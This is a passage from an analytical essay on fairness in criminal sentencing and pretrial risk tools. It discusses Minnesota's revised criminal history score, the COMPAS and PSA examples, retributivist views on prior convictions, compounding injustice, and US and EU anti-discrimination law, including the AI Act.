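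The Commission's reasons concern both prediction and blame. It cited research suggesting that people who stay out of trouble for seven to ten years are about as likely to offend as anyone else. Its other main source, a study by Laskorunsky of the Robina Institute, found that custody points identified only one in 100 of the people who reoffended, that juvenile records did not significantly predict reoffending, and that removing the juvenile points would reduce sentencing disparity.

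The revised guidelines say that prior convictions indicate a person's risk and may also add to blame for the current offence. The score is therefore a merit proxy for both risk and blame, but evidence about reoffending can test only how well it measures risk.

The Commission's staff forecast how the whole package would change the prison population. The table shows prisoners per 100,000 adults.

| Group | 2023 | Forecast after the changes | Change |
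|---|---|---|---|
| White | 104 | 93 | −10.6% |
| Black | 950 | 866 | −8.9% |
| American Indian | 1,100 | 961 | −12.7% |
| Hispanic | 174 | 151 | −13.0% |
| Asian | 88 | 78 | −11.8% |

The gap between the Black and white rates would shrink from 846 to 773 per 100,000, but the ratio would rise slightly, from 9.1 to 9.3. Whether the package would reduce disparity therefore depends on which of these measures is used, as did the verdicts on the three rules in the invented county.

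The forecast does not isolate the effect of the new history score, because the package also raised the severity of several offences. Evans's assault moved from level 4 to level 5, and for someone with a score of 3, that change alone turns a stayed sentence of 21 months into 33 months in prison. The staff also assumed that the legislature would adopt related changes to the law and that future defendants would resemble past ones. The rules have been in force for only four months, which is too short to show their effect on the prison population.

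The grid changed in public, unlike a private auditor's rule. The Commission met 12 times in 2025, held two public hearings and adopted the package by 10 votes to 1. The legislature then had until August to block it. Anyone can read the new definition of a prior, the reasons for it and the forecast.

### From a risk score to a sentence

Some states also let judges use a risk score when choosing a sentence. Pennsylvania law permits this as long as the sentence stays within the guidelines. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) simulated what could happen if judges there used COMPAS. The simulation covered 6,150 Black and white defendants from the Broward file and matched each charge degree, from second-degree misdemeanour to first-degree felony, to an approximate Pennsylvania sentence range.

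Chouldechova tried two ways of choosing a sentence between the minimum, t_min, and the maximum, t_max. The first gives the minimum to anyone with a COMPAS score of 4 or less and the maximum to everyone else. The second increases the sentence steadily with the score s:

t_min + (s − 1)(t_max − t_min)/9.

Suppose Baker and Diaz each have a felony charge and one prior offence, so the range for both is 6 to 15 months. Baker's score is 6 and Diaz's is 3. Under the first rule, Baker gets 15 months and Diaz gets 6. Under the second, Baker gets 11 months and Diaz gets 8.

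Under the first rule, the average racial gap follows directly from the error rates. Among people who are not rearrested, it is

(t_max − t_min)(FPR_b − FPR_w),

with b for Black and w for white defendants. With a range of nine months and the error rates in ProPublica's table, Black defendants would get 1.9 months more on average. For people who are rearrested, the gap depends on the difference in false negative rates and comes to 1.8 months. (The 2017 paper accidentally swaps the minimum and maximum when it defines the rule, but Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, an earlier version, has them the right way round.)

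In the simulation, Black defendants received longer sentences on average under both rules, whether or not they were later rearrested. The differences were statistically significant at every charge degree except first-degree felony, which had few defendants. Treating equal scores equally did not prevent this, because the scores were distributed differently by race.

As in ProPublica's regression, age, sex, prior count and charge degree did not fully explain the gap in scores between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants' odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times those of white defendants before adjusting for these four factors and 1.7 times after.

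The simulation leaves out the grid's history axis because the Broward file has too little information to calculate Pennsylvania's prior record score. Chouldechova gave everyone a score of 1 instead, so all of the simulated gap within a charge degree comes from COMPAS. If Black defendants had higher prior record scores on average, a real grid would widen the gap. Chouldechova also assumed that judges follow the risk score mechanically, whereas Minnesota's judges often depart even from official recommendations.

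### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, is a risk tool for decisions about release before trial. Its nine factors are age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, recent missed court dates, older missed court dates and any previous sentence to jail or prison. The tool produces a score for the risk of missing court, a score for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence.

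Seven of the factors count toward the new-arrest score. Suppose Adams's three priors and Baker's one are all non-violent felony convictions that ended in probation, and neither man has a pending charge or a missed court date.

| Factor | Points available | Adams, aged 41 | Baker, aged 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
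| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Previous sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 1 | 3 |

The tool converts these totals to a scale from 1 to 6, on which Adams scores 2 and Baker scores 3. Baker scores higher despite having fewer priors because the PSA records whether someone has a felony conviction but not how many, and because it adds points for youth. Whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour does not affect the score. An auditor who accepted only prior count and charge degree as reasons for different scores would object to Baker's higher score, but the PSA's designers chose its features to predict behaviour.

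Each court system that uses the PSA adopts its own table for combining the scores for missing court and for a new arrest into a recommendation, so the scores do not determine what happens to a defendant. With the same scores, Baker could be recommended for release without conditions in one county and for supervision in another, because the counties disagree about how much risk justifies a restriction.

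Judges may ignore a risk tool's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw Public Safety Assessment (PSA) results in some cases and not in others. Seeing the results made little overall difference to the judges' decisions or to racial gaps in those decisions. Simulations may therefore overestimate both the disparity that a tool with unequal scores produces in court and the reduction that a tool with fairer scores achieves.

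## Whether prior record and charge should count

People who want courts to rely on prior record and charge often appeal to the maxim "treat like cases alike", but it can be applied only after someone has decided which features make cases alike. Baker and Diaz, two of the invented defendants from earlier sections, each have a felony charge and one prior offence, but Baker is 22 and Diaz is 45. The maxim supports giving them the same outcome only if charge and record matter and age does not.

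The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the principle of equality is empty. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. To know which respects matter, a court needs a standard for how to treat people with particular characteristics. Once it has that standard, the court can apply it to one person at a time, and comparing people adds nothing. Baker is not high risk under the rule "high risk if the charge is a felony and there are at least two priors", since he has only one prior, and the court can decide this without looking at Diaz's file. Westen concluded that lawyers should give up the language of equality because it causes confusion and errors in reasoning.

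Besides choosing the relevant features, somebody must decide how finely to measure them. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of a later book by Westen, gives the example of two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces. They differ on a scientific balance, but a grocer's scale shows a pound for both. The right scale depends on the purpose of the weighing. Similarly, a defendant with one prior and a defendant with two are alike if the court sorts people into "0–2" and "3+", but different if it counts each prior.

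Waldron accepts much of Westen's argument but thinks equality can help people choose a standard. During the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, Israel gave gas masks to its citizens but not to the inhabitants of the occupied territories, and said there were too few for everyone. Waldron compares this with two other ways to share the masks. The government could put rescue workers first, which helps everybody, since anyone may need rescue. Or it could put the most vulnerable first. If people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm and people without one have a 50% chance, giving masks to the second group brings the two risks closer together. Putting citizens first offers nothing to the other people the government rules. Equal concern for everyone therefore rules out that principle, but it does not decide between the other two.

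Equal concern would also exclude some rules for defendants, such as one whose designer picked the features to spare a favoured group. A standard is suspect if its author chose it for the result, as in Waldron's example of a party guest who says redheads should get a double helping of cake and is the only redhead present. But equal concern does not determine whether a court should respond to blame or to danger, since supporters of either can claim to take everybody's interests into account. The choice of features depends on which of these purposes the court adopts.

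### Does an earlier offence add to blame?

Courts punish repeat offenders more severely than first offenders. In *Prior Record Enhancements at Sentencing*, Mitchell, Frase and colleagues (2018) call this practice universal but hard to justify. The simplest justification is that people with a record are more likely to offend again. Retributivists can't use it, because they think punishment should match what the offender deserves. In *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing*, von Hirsch (1981) explains that a sentence based on desert must reflect blame for what the person has done, regardless of what they may do next. Retributivists are sharply divided over whether a record affects that blame, according to *Retributivist Perspectives on an Offender's Criminal or Crime-Free Past*.

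Some legal theorists count only the current offence. George Fletcher held that the punishment an offender deserves depends on how wrong the act was and how far the offender chose it, and that an old conviction changes neither. He suspected that a second offence seems worse only because it looks like defiance, as when a child keeps breaking a parent's rules. He argued that officials in a liberal society have no right to treat crime as a challenge to their personal authority.

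Von Hirsch defends a sentencing discount for first offenders that shrinks with each later conviction. Blame falls on a person as well as on an act, so someone who has behaved well until now can plead that the act was out of character. The plea deserves some weight because people are fallible, and because a person who takes criticism seriously should get a chance to respond to it. It becomes less convincing each time the person reoffends. Eventually the discount is gone and the offender gets the full punishment for the current offence, but no more, because they have already been punished for the earlier ones.

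Von Hirsch argues that this reasoning does not depend on predicting future conduct. In his example, a university can refuse a professor a teaching prize for always being late for class, even after the professor has retired and nobody expects another late class. The reply to Fletcher is that friends blame each other more for a repeated wrong even though they have no authority over each other.

Another critic, Richard Singer, feared that a court that examines someone's record will go on to examine their whole life. Von Hirsch answers that privacy and personal freedom limit what a sentencing court may consider, just as they limit what the state may make a crime. He also points out that ignoring records could make punishment harsher. If first offenders deserve no discount, a person who threatens violence for the first time might deserve prison.

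A third group of retributivists thinks that repetition makes the new offence more blameworthy, and sets no limit on the increases. *Recidivism as Omission* (Lee, 2009) argues that conviction and punishment change a person's relationship with the state and create obligations, which someone who reoffends has failed to meet. The state has obligations too, and may share the blame. If it releases people with nowhere to live, for example, it has a weaker case for punishing them more if they reoffend. Lee rejects the usual reasons for blaming repeat offenders more, that they are bad people or defy authority.

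Lewis (2021), in *The Paradox of Recidivism*, argues instead that because of the burdens of a criminal record, courts should give repeat offenders a shorter sentence than first offenders for the same crime. In the United States, these burdens can include legal penalties beyond the sentence, such as exclusion from certain jobs, and the social conditions those penalties create.

Courts punish repeat offenders much more harshly than the fading discount can explain. Lewis reports that prior convictions lengthen punishment sixfold on average in states with sentencing guidelines. For a discount to justify that, a first offender would have to deserve one-sixth of the full sentence, but von Hirsch describes first offenders as "somewhat" less to blame. Roberts, Frase and Hester (2019) object in *Adverse Impacts on Offense-Based Proportionality and Prison-Use Priorities* that the more weight a sentence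 gives to the record, the less it can give to the seriousness of the current offence. Krishnamurthi argues that courts should stop punishing repeat offenders more harshly than first offenders, because nobody has given the rigorous justification that unequal treatment requires.

A risk theorist can avoid these disputes about blame but needs more evidence than a correlation between record and reoffending. In *The Paradox of Recidivism*, Lewis accepts that a record predicts reoffending and asks whether longer sentences therefore prevent crime. If a court imprisons a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the business, drug sales may not fall, so a record can predict reoffending well and still be a poor reason for a longer sentence.

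### Five rules for two defendants

Suppose a court has convicted Adams and Baker of the same felony, for which the full sentence is 12 months. Adams is 41 and has three earlier convictions, while Baker is 22 and has one. The table gives a simple rule for each view. The months are invented, but the risk rule uses the scores from the previous section, where Adams got 2 and Baker got 3 on the Public Safety Assessment's scale for new arrests.

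| View | Rule | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current offence counts | 12 months for everyone | 12 | 12 |
| First offenders get a fading discount | 6 months, plus 2 for each prior, up to 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Repetition adds blame | 12 months, plus 2 for each prior | 18 | 14 |
| The burdens of a record reduce blame | 12 months, minus 1 for each prior | 9 | 11 |
| Risk decides | 6 months for each point on the scale | 12 | 18 |

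The views also differ on which man should get the longer sentence. Adams gets more under the fading discount and the added-blame rule, and Baker gets more under Lewis's view and the risk rule. Even the ordering by seriousness, which seemed less controversial than a fair-outcome rule, is incompatible with Lewis's view and with any risk rule under which Baker's youth outweighs Adams's record.

The fading discount and the added-blame rule both give Adams a longer sentence than Baker, but they diverge for longer records. Someone with ten priors would get 12 months under the fading discount and 32 under the added-blame rule. A rule that treats everybody with at least three priors alike therefore fits the fading discount better. Official grids fall between the two because their sentences stop increasing only after a long record.

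The choice of view also determines what should count as a prior. Von Hirsch's argument concerns people whom a court has convicted and punished, because they have had the chance to respond to blame. Someone whose arrest was dropped has had no such chance, but a risk theorist can still count the arrest if it improves prediction.

### Why charge degree fits desert better than risk

All the retributivists above agree that the seriousness of the current offence matters, and for them it is the central fact in sentencing. Charge degree is a crude merit proxy for it, because it puts a serious assault and a large theft in the same class if both are felonies, and because it reflects what a prosecutor chose to file.

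A risk theorist cares about the charge only as far as it predicts something. Someone who commits a grave offence in circumstances that are unlikely to recur may be less likely to reoffend than someone who commits petty thefts every month. The Public Safety Assessment omits charge degree, but this is only modest evidence against charge degree as a predictor, because the tool's designers may have left it out for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

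Before trial, no court has found the defendant guilty, so desert cannot justify jail for an offence the person may not have committed. Counting a felony charge then has to be justified by risk, for example by arguing that someone who faces a long sentence has more reason to flee. Desert cannot justify jail for earlier convictions either, because the person has already served the punishment for them. A rule that combines priors and charge degree may therefore be a reasonable standard for sentencing but a poor one for pretrial release.

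### Records that result from injustice

One objection to using a person's record is that it may misstate what they did, as the earlier evidence on arrests and charging suggests. Another objection applies even to accurate records. Suppose an unjust housing policy confined a family to a district with few jobs, and a son who grew up there committed two burglaries. His prior count of two is correct, but it is partly a result of the policy. If a court detains him because of that count, the original injustice harms him further.

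The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Hellman argues that people extend an earlier wrong when they treat its effects as a reason to disadvantage its victim, and that they have a moral reason to avoid doing so even if they had no part in the original wrong. The duty concerns the decision-maker's reasons, so better record-keeping cannot satisfy it.

In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi make a related argument about criminal trials. If prosecutors use past misconduct as evidence, an innocent person with a record faces a risk of wrongful conviction that an innocent person without one does not. Uneven risk is not always unfair. For example, if a burglar leaves size 10 footprints, it is not unfair that only people with size 10 shoes risk a mistaken conviction on that evidence. Di Bello and colleagues object when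 the risk is uneven because of a protected or socially important characteristic. Prior record would fail their test if discrimination gave a group longer records and courts then used those records to convict.

Di Bello and colleagues also distinguish diagnostic evidence, which the crime produced, such as a fingerprint, from predictive evidence, which existed before the crime, such as a prior record. Courts can prefer diagnostic evidence at trial, but not when deciding on release, because the crime they fear has not happened and any evidence about it must be predictive. Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far their argument extends beyond trials.

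Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, doubts that a better set of features could solve the problem. He argues that even a risk tool that never made a mistake would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has put Black Americans in conditions that lead to more crime. He considers this difference in risk real and separate from any bias in arrests.

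Defenders of such a tool reply that it judges all defendants by the same standard, their likelihood of reoffending. Green calls this the "fair contest" response and compares it to college admissions. A college that judges everyone by grades and test scores treats similar applicants alike but carries over the inequalities between their schools. Changing the cut-off for one group wouldn't be enough for Green either, since it leaves the unequal conditions and the harmful consequences in place. He would instead reduce the disparities that people bring to the decision and the harm to those who do badly in it. If a high-risk label led to help with housing instead of jail, a racial gap in labels would do less damage.

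That approach offers little to a judge who has to decide today whether to release someone. The judge could ignore the record, but supporters of using it rightly object that this causes harms, the first of which is to victims. The burglar's neighbours may have suffered under the same housing policy, and they are owed equal concern. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that if Broward detained defendants of each race at equal rates, those released would commit 9% more violent crime. That figure is for a parity constraint, not for dropping prior record, but it shows that the harm need not be trivial.

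Leaving out prior count also harms people with short records, because a court in the invented county then can't tell group A's lower-risk felony defendants from the rest. If it detains them all based on the group's average risk, it jails people it would have released had it considered their records.

Both replies are strongest when the earlier offence was violent and weakest when it was one that police find mainly by looking for it. A court could therefore count convictions for robbery and ignore those for drug possession. This would not fully satisfy Hellman's duty, because injustice may also have contributed to the robbery, but it would limit the burden to cases where the record is most informative about danger to others.

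### "Similarly situated" in US law

US courts read the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment as a requirement to treat similarly situated people alike. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched court decisions, statutes and regulations for the fairness notions that computer scientists use. They consider the equal protection requirement a constitutional basis for individual fairness and trace it from *Royster Guano v. Virginia* (1920) to *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985).

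These cases do not supply a similarity metric. In *Dobbert v. Florida* (1977), a man sentenced to death under a new statute pointed out that other prisoners' death sentences had been commuted after the Supreme Court's *Furman* decision of 1972. The Court held that he was not similarly situated, because he was neither tried nor sentenced before *Furman*. The decisive feature was the date of the proceedings, which few people would count among the things that make two offenders alike. An opinion in *Cleburne* describes people as "entitled to be treated equally with respect to something", and a judge has to decide what that something is. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, draws on Westen to argue that the idea of equality includes no standard for deciding who is similarly situated.

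A court can look for that standard in the purpose of a law. If a bail statute is meant to bring people back to court, missed court dates are relevant and hair colour is not. This gives the constitutional command some content, but only through the legislature's choice of purpose, as Westen would expect.

The choice of features can also decide the outcome of a case. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges racially selective prosecution must show that prosecutors did not charge similarly situated people of another race. If charge and prior offences define similarity, Baker must find someone of another race with a felony-level offence and one prior offence whom prosecutors did not charge. Each extra feature a court requires makes such a person harder to find.

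Group disparities alone rarely win a constitutional case. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court said that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant" but refused to strike down a law for that reason alone. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for group fairness, but the decision supports it only weakly.

Courts also scrutinize some classifications more closely than others. A government that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important interest, and one by age need only be rationally related to a legitimate interest. Courts normally review the use of prior record and charge degree as leniently as the use of age, so a rule based on them is likely to survive even if better rules exist.

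Legislatures have been more specific than courts about which features count, though they don't agree. The federal Bail Reform Act lists criminal history among the facts a judge must consider. Pennsylvania's regulations include age, sex and prior convictions in a risk tool for sentencing. New Jersey law forbids release recommendations that discriminate by gender, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved COMPAS's use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found rules about permitted inputs and group disparities, but no statute or regulation stating how similar two defendants must be to deserve the same treatment.

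### Justification in European law

European law requires a stronger justification than US courts usually demand for an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. This is called indirect discrimination, and it is lawful only if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If another rule would achieve the same aim with less disadvantage, the user should adopt that rule instead. A rule such as "3+ priors" would be hard to defend if counting only recent convictions worked as well and narrowed the gap between groups.

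UK law has a similar structure. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain that removing a protected attribute does not guarantee compliance, because UK courts also treat the use of a feature that corresponds exactly to the attribute as direct discrimination, such as a state retirement age that differs between men and women. Prior count does not correspond exactly to race, so a challenge to it would usually concern indirect discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the law accepts some real differences between people as grounds for different treatment, which a demand for equal outcomes can overlook.

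Legal scholars have proposed conditional demographic disparity as a statistical aid for European courts. For each value r of an explanatory feature R, it compares the share of the disadvantaged group among people with the good outcome and among people with the bad one. There is no disparity if

P(A=a ∣ D=0, R=r) = P(A=a ∣ D=1, R=r).

This holds exactly when the label is independent of group among people with the same R, so in its exact form the test is conditional statistical parity. Its result depends just as much on the choice of R. Under the rule "3+ priors" in the invented county, group A makes up 71% of the felony defendants labelled high risk and 40% of those without the label, a large disparity if a court accepts charge degree as the explanation. If the court instead accepts the prior-count bands, everyone in a band has the same label, so no band contains both labelled and unlabelled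 defendants to compare.

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, calculated the measure on the Broward records. They used prior count as R, in bands of 0, 1–3 and more than 3, and trained models to predict rearrest. The table gives their results by race as ratios, where 1 means no disparity.

| Outcome | Statistical parity | Conditional measure |
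|---|---|---|
| Recorded rearrest | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Prediction without a fairness constraint | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Prediction pushed towards statistical parity | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Pushing the model towards equal overall rates made the conditional measure worse. When one group has longer records, a model can equalise the overall rates only by treating people in the same band differently depending on their group. Whether that is a remedy or a new injustice depends on whether prior count is a good reason for the gap. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers say they kept only Black and white defendants but report 7,214 people, which is the size of the whole file.

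Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues write that legal or subject experts should choose R, and they cite a proposal to let the courts choose it in each case. They had no such experts, so they chose R arbitrarily. Telukunta and Nadendla did the same, as did Plečko and Bareinboim.

### The EU's ban on some crime prediction

The EU's AI Act regulates prediction more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

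The exception concerns involvement in a particular criminal activity. It would cover software that helps a detective sort evidence about a burglary, but it does not clearly cover a forecast that a past burglar will offend again, even if the forecast relies on a conviction, which is an objective and verifiable fact.

The word "solely" narrows the Act's ban. The Act separately lists, as high-risk but permitted, law-enforcement systems that assess the risk of reoffending without relying only on profiling. Nguyen and colleagues go further than the text when they state that the Act bans recidivism tools and probably forbids the use of demographic features in any such tool. A system that combines a record with other evidence and human judgement may be lawful, while one that calculates a forecast from personal data alone risks being banned.

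A simple written rule may fall outside the Act, whose recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people. A court clerk could apply "felony and at least two priors" from a printed sheet without using an AI system, but a model that learned the same rule from data might be subject to the Act. Both would give each defendant the same label, so whether the Act applies does not depend on whether the features are fair.

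### Who should choose the features

Neither the maxim nor the law gives a complete list of the features that should count, so someone has to write one. A tool's designer knows the data best but has the weakest claim to decide, because the designer can add features until a disparity disappears, may profit if the tool passes, and does not suffer the harm if it is wrong.

Experts can establish whether a feature predicts rearrest and how far police practice distorts it, but they have no comparable method for deciding whether blame or danger should determine a sentence. Retributivists have disagreed about prior record for decades, and better data would not settle their dispute. Judges can adapt the list of features to each case, but two judges may then use different lists for similar cases.

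A legislature or public commission has the authority to choose the purpose and can do so openly. The Sentencing Project reports that in 2023 Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reduced the effect of criminal records and Washington's legislature restricted the use of juvenile adjudications. But the people who live under the rule have little say in it. Most US states bar people with felony convictions from voting, at least while they are in prison.

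Asking the affected public would correct for that, but surveys suggest it would not produce a complete rule, because people who accept prior record as a feature still disagree about which records are alike. Defendants and their lawyers can add more specific knowledge of how entries came to be on a record, including guilty pleas people entered to get out of jail and arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

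These strengths suggest dividing the work. The legislature would state the purpose and the permitted features, experts would test whether each feature serves that purpose, and affected people would be able to challenge both the list of features and the entries in their own files. Minnesota's commission followed much of this pattern when it published its reasons and held hearings before changing its grid.

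### The case for a short written rule

The best argument for a rule such as "felony and at least two priors" is that a defendant can check it. If Baker is labelled high-risk but has only one prior, he can show the mistake. If his file lists two, he can ask whether one belongs to somebody else. Because he knows the cut-off, he can also argue that it is too low.

Defendants have much less evidence for challenging a risk score when the method is secret or the judge does not explain how the score affected the decision. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), Michigan defendants argued that COMPAS scores had denied them an individual sentencing decision. The appeals court rejected the claim because they had no evidence that the judges gave the scores any weight. In the New York case *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), an expert could inspect COMPAS material only under strict confidentiality. California now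 requires that the public be told how its pretrial tools score and weight each item, which gives longer rules some of the advantages of a short one.

Writing the rule down in advance also makes it harder to choose features to suit a known person, as Waldron's redheaded guest did. A judge relying on a general impression can stress Baker's youth but ignore another defendant's. Under a published rule, the judge has to apply the same features in both cases or explain the departure.

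Short rules lose some accuracy and, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed, sometimes equity. A court can reduce the loss by letting judges depart from the rule if they give written reasons, which the defendant can then contest.

Green argues that formal methods make people state their values openly, as supporters say, but only about the decision in front of them. People debating whether the cut-off should be two priors or three take for granted that anyone above it goes to jail. Baker can use the rule to show that his label is wrong, but not to argue that the county should offer supervision or housing to the people whose labels are right.
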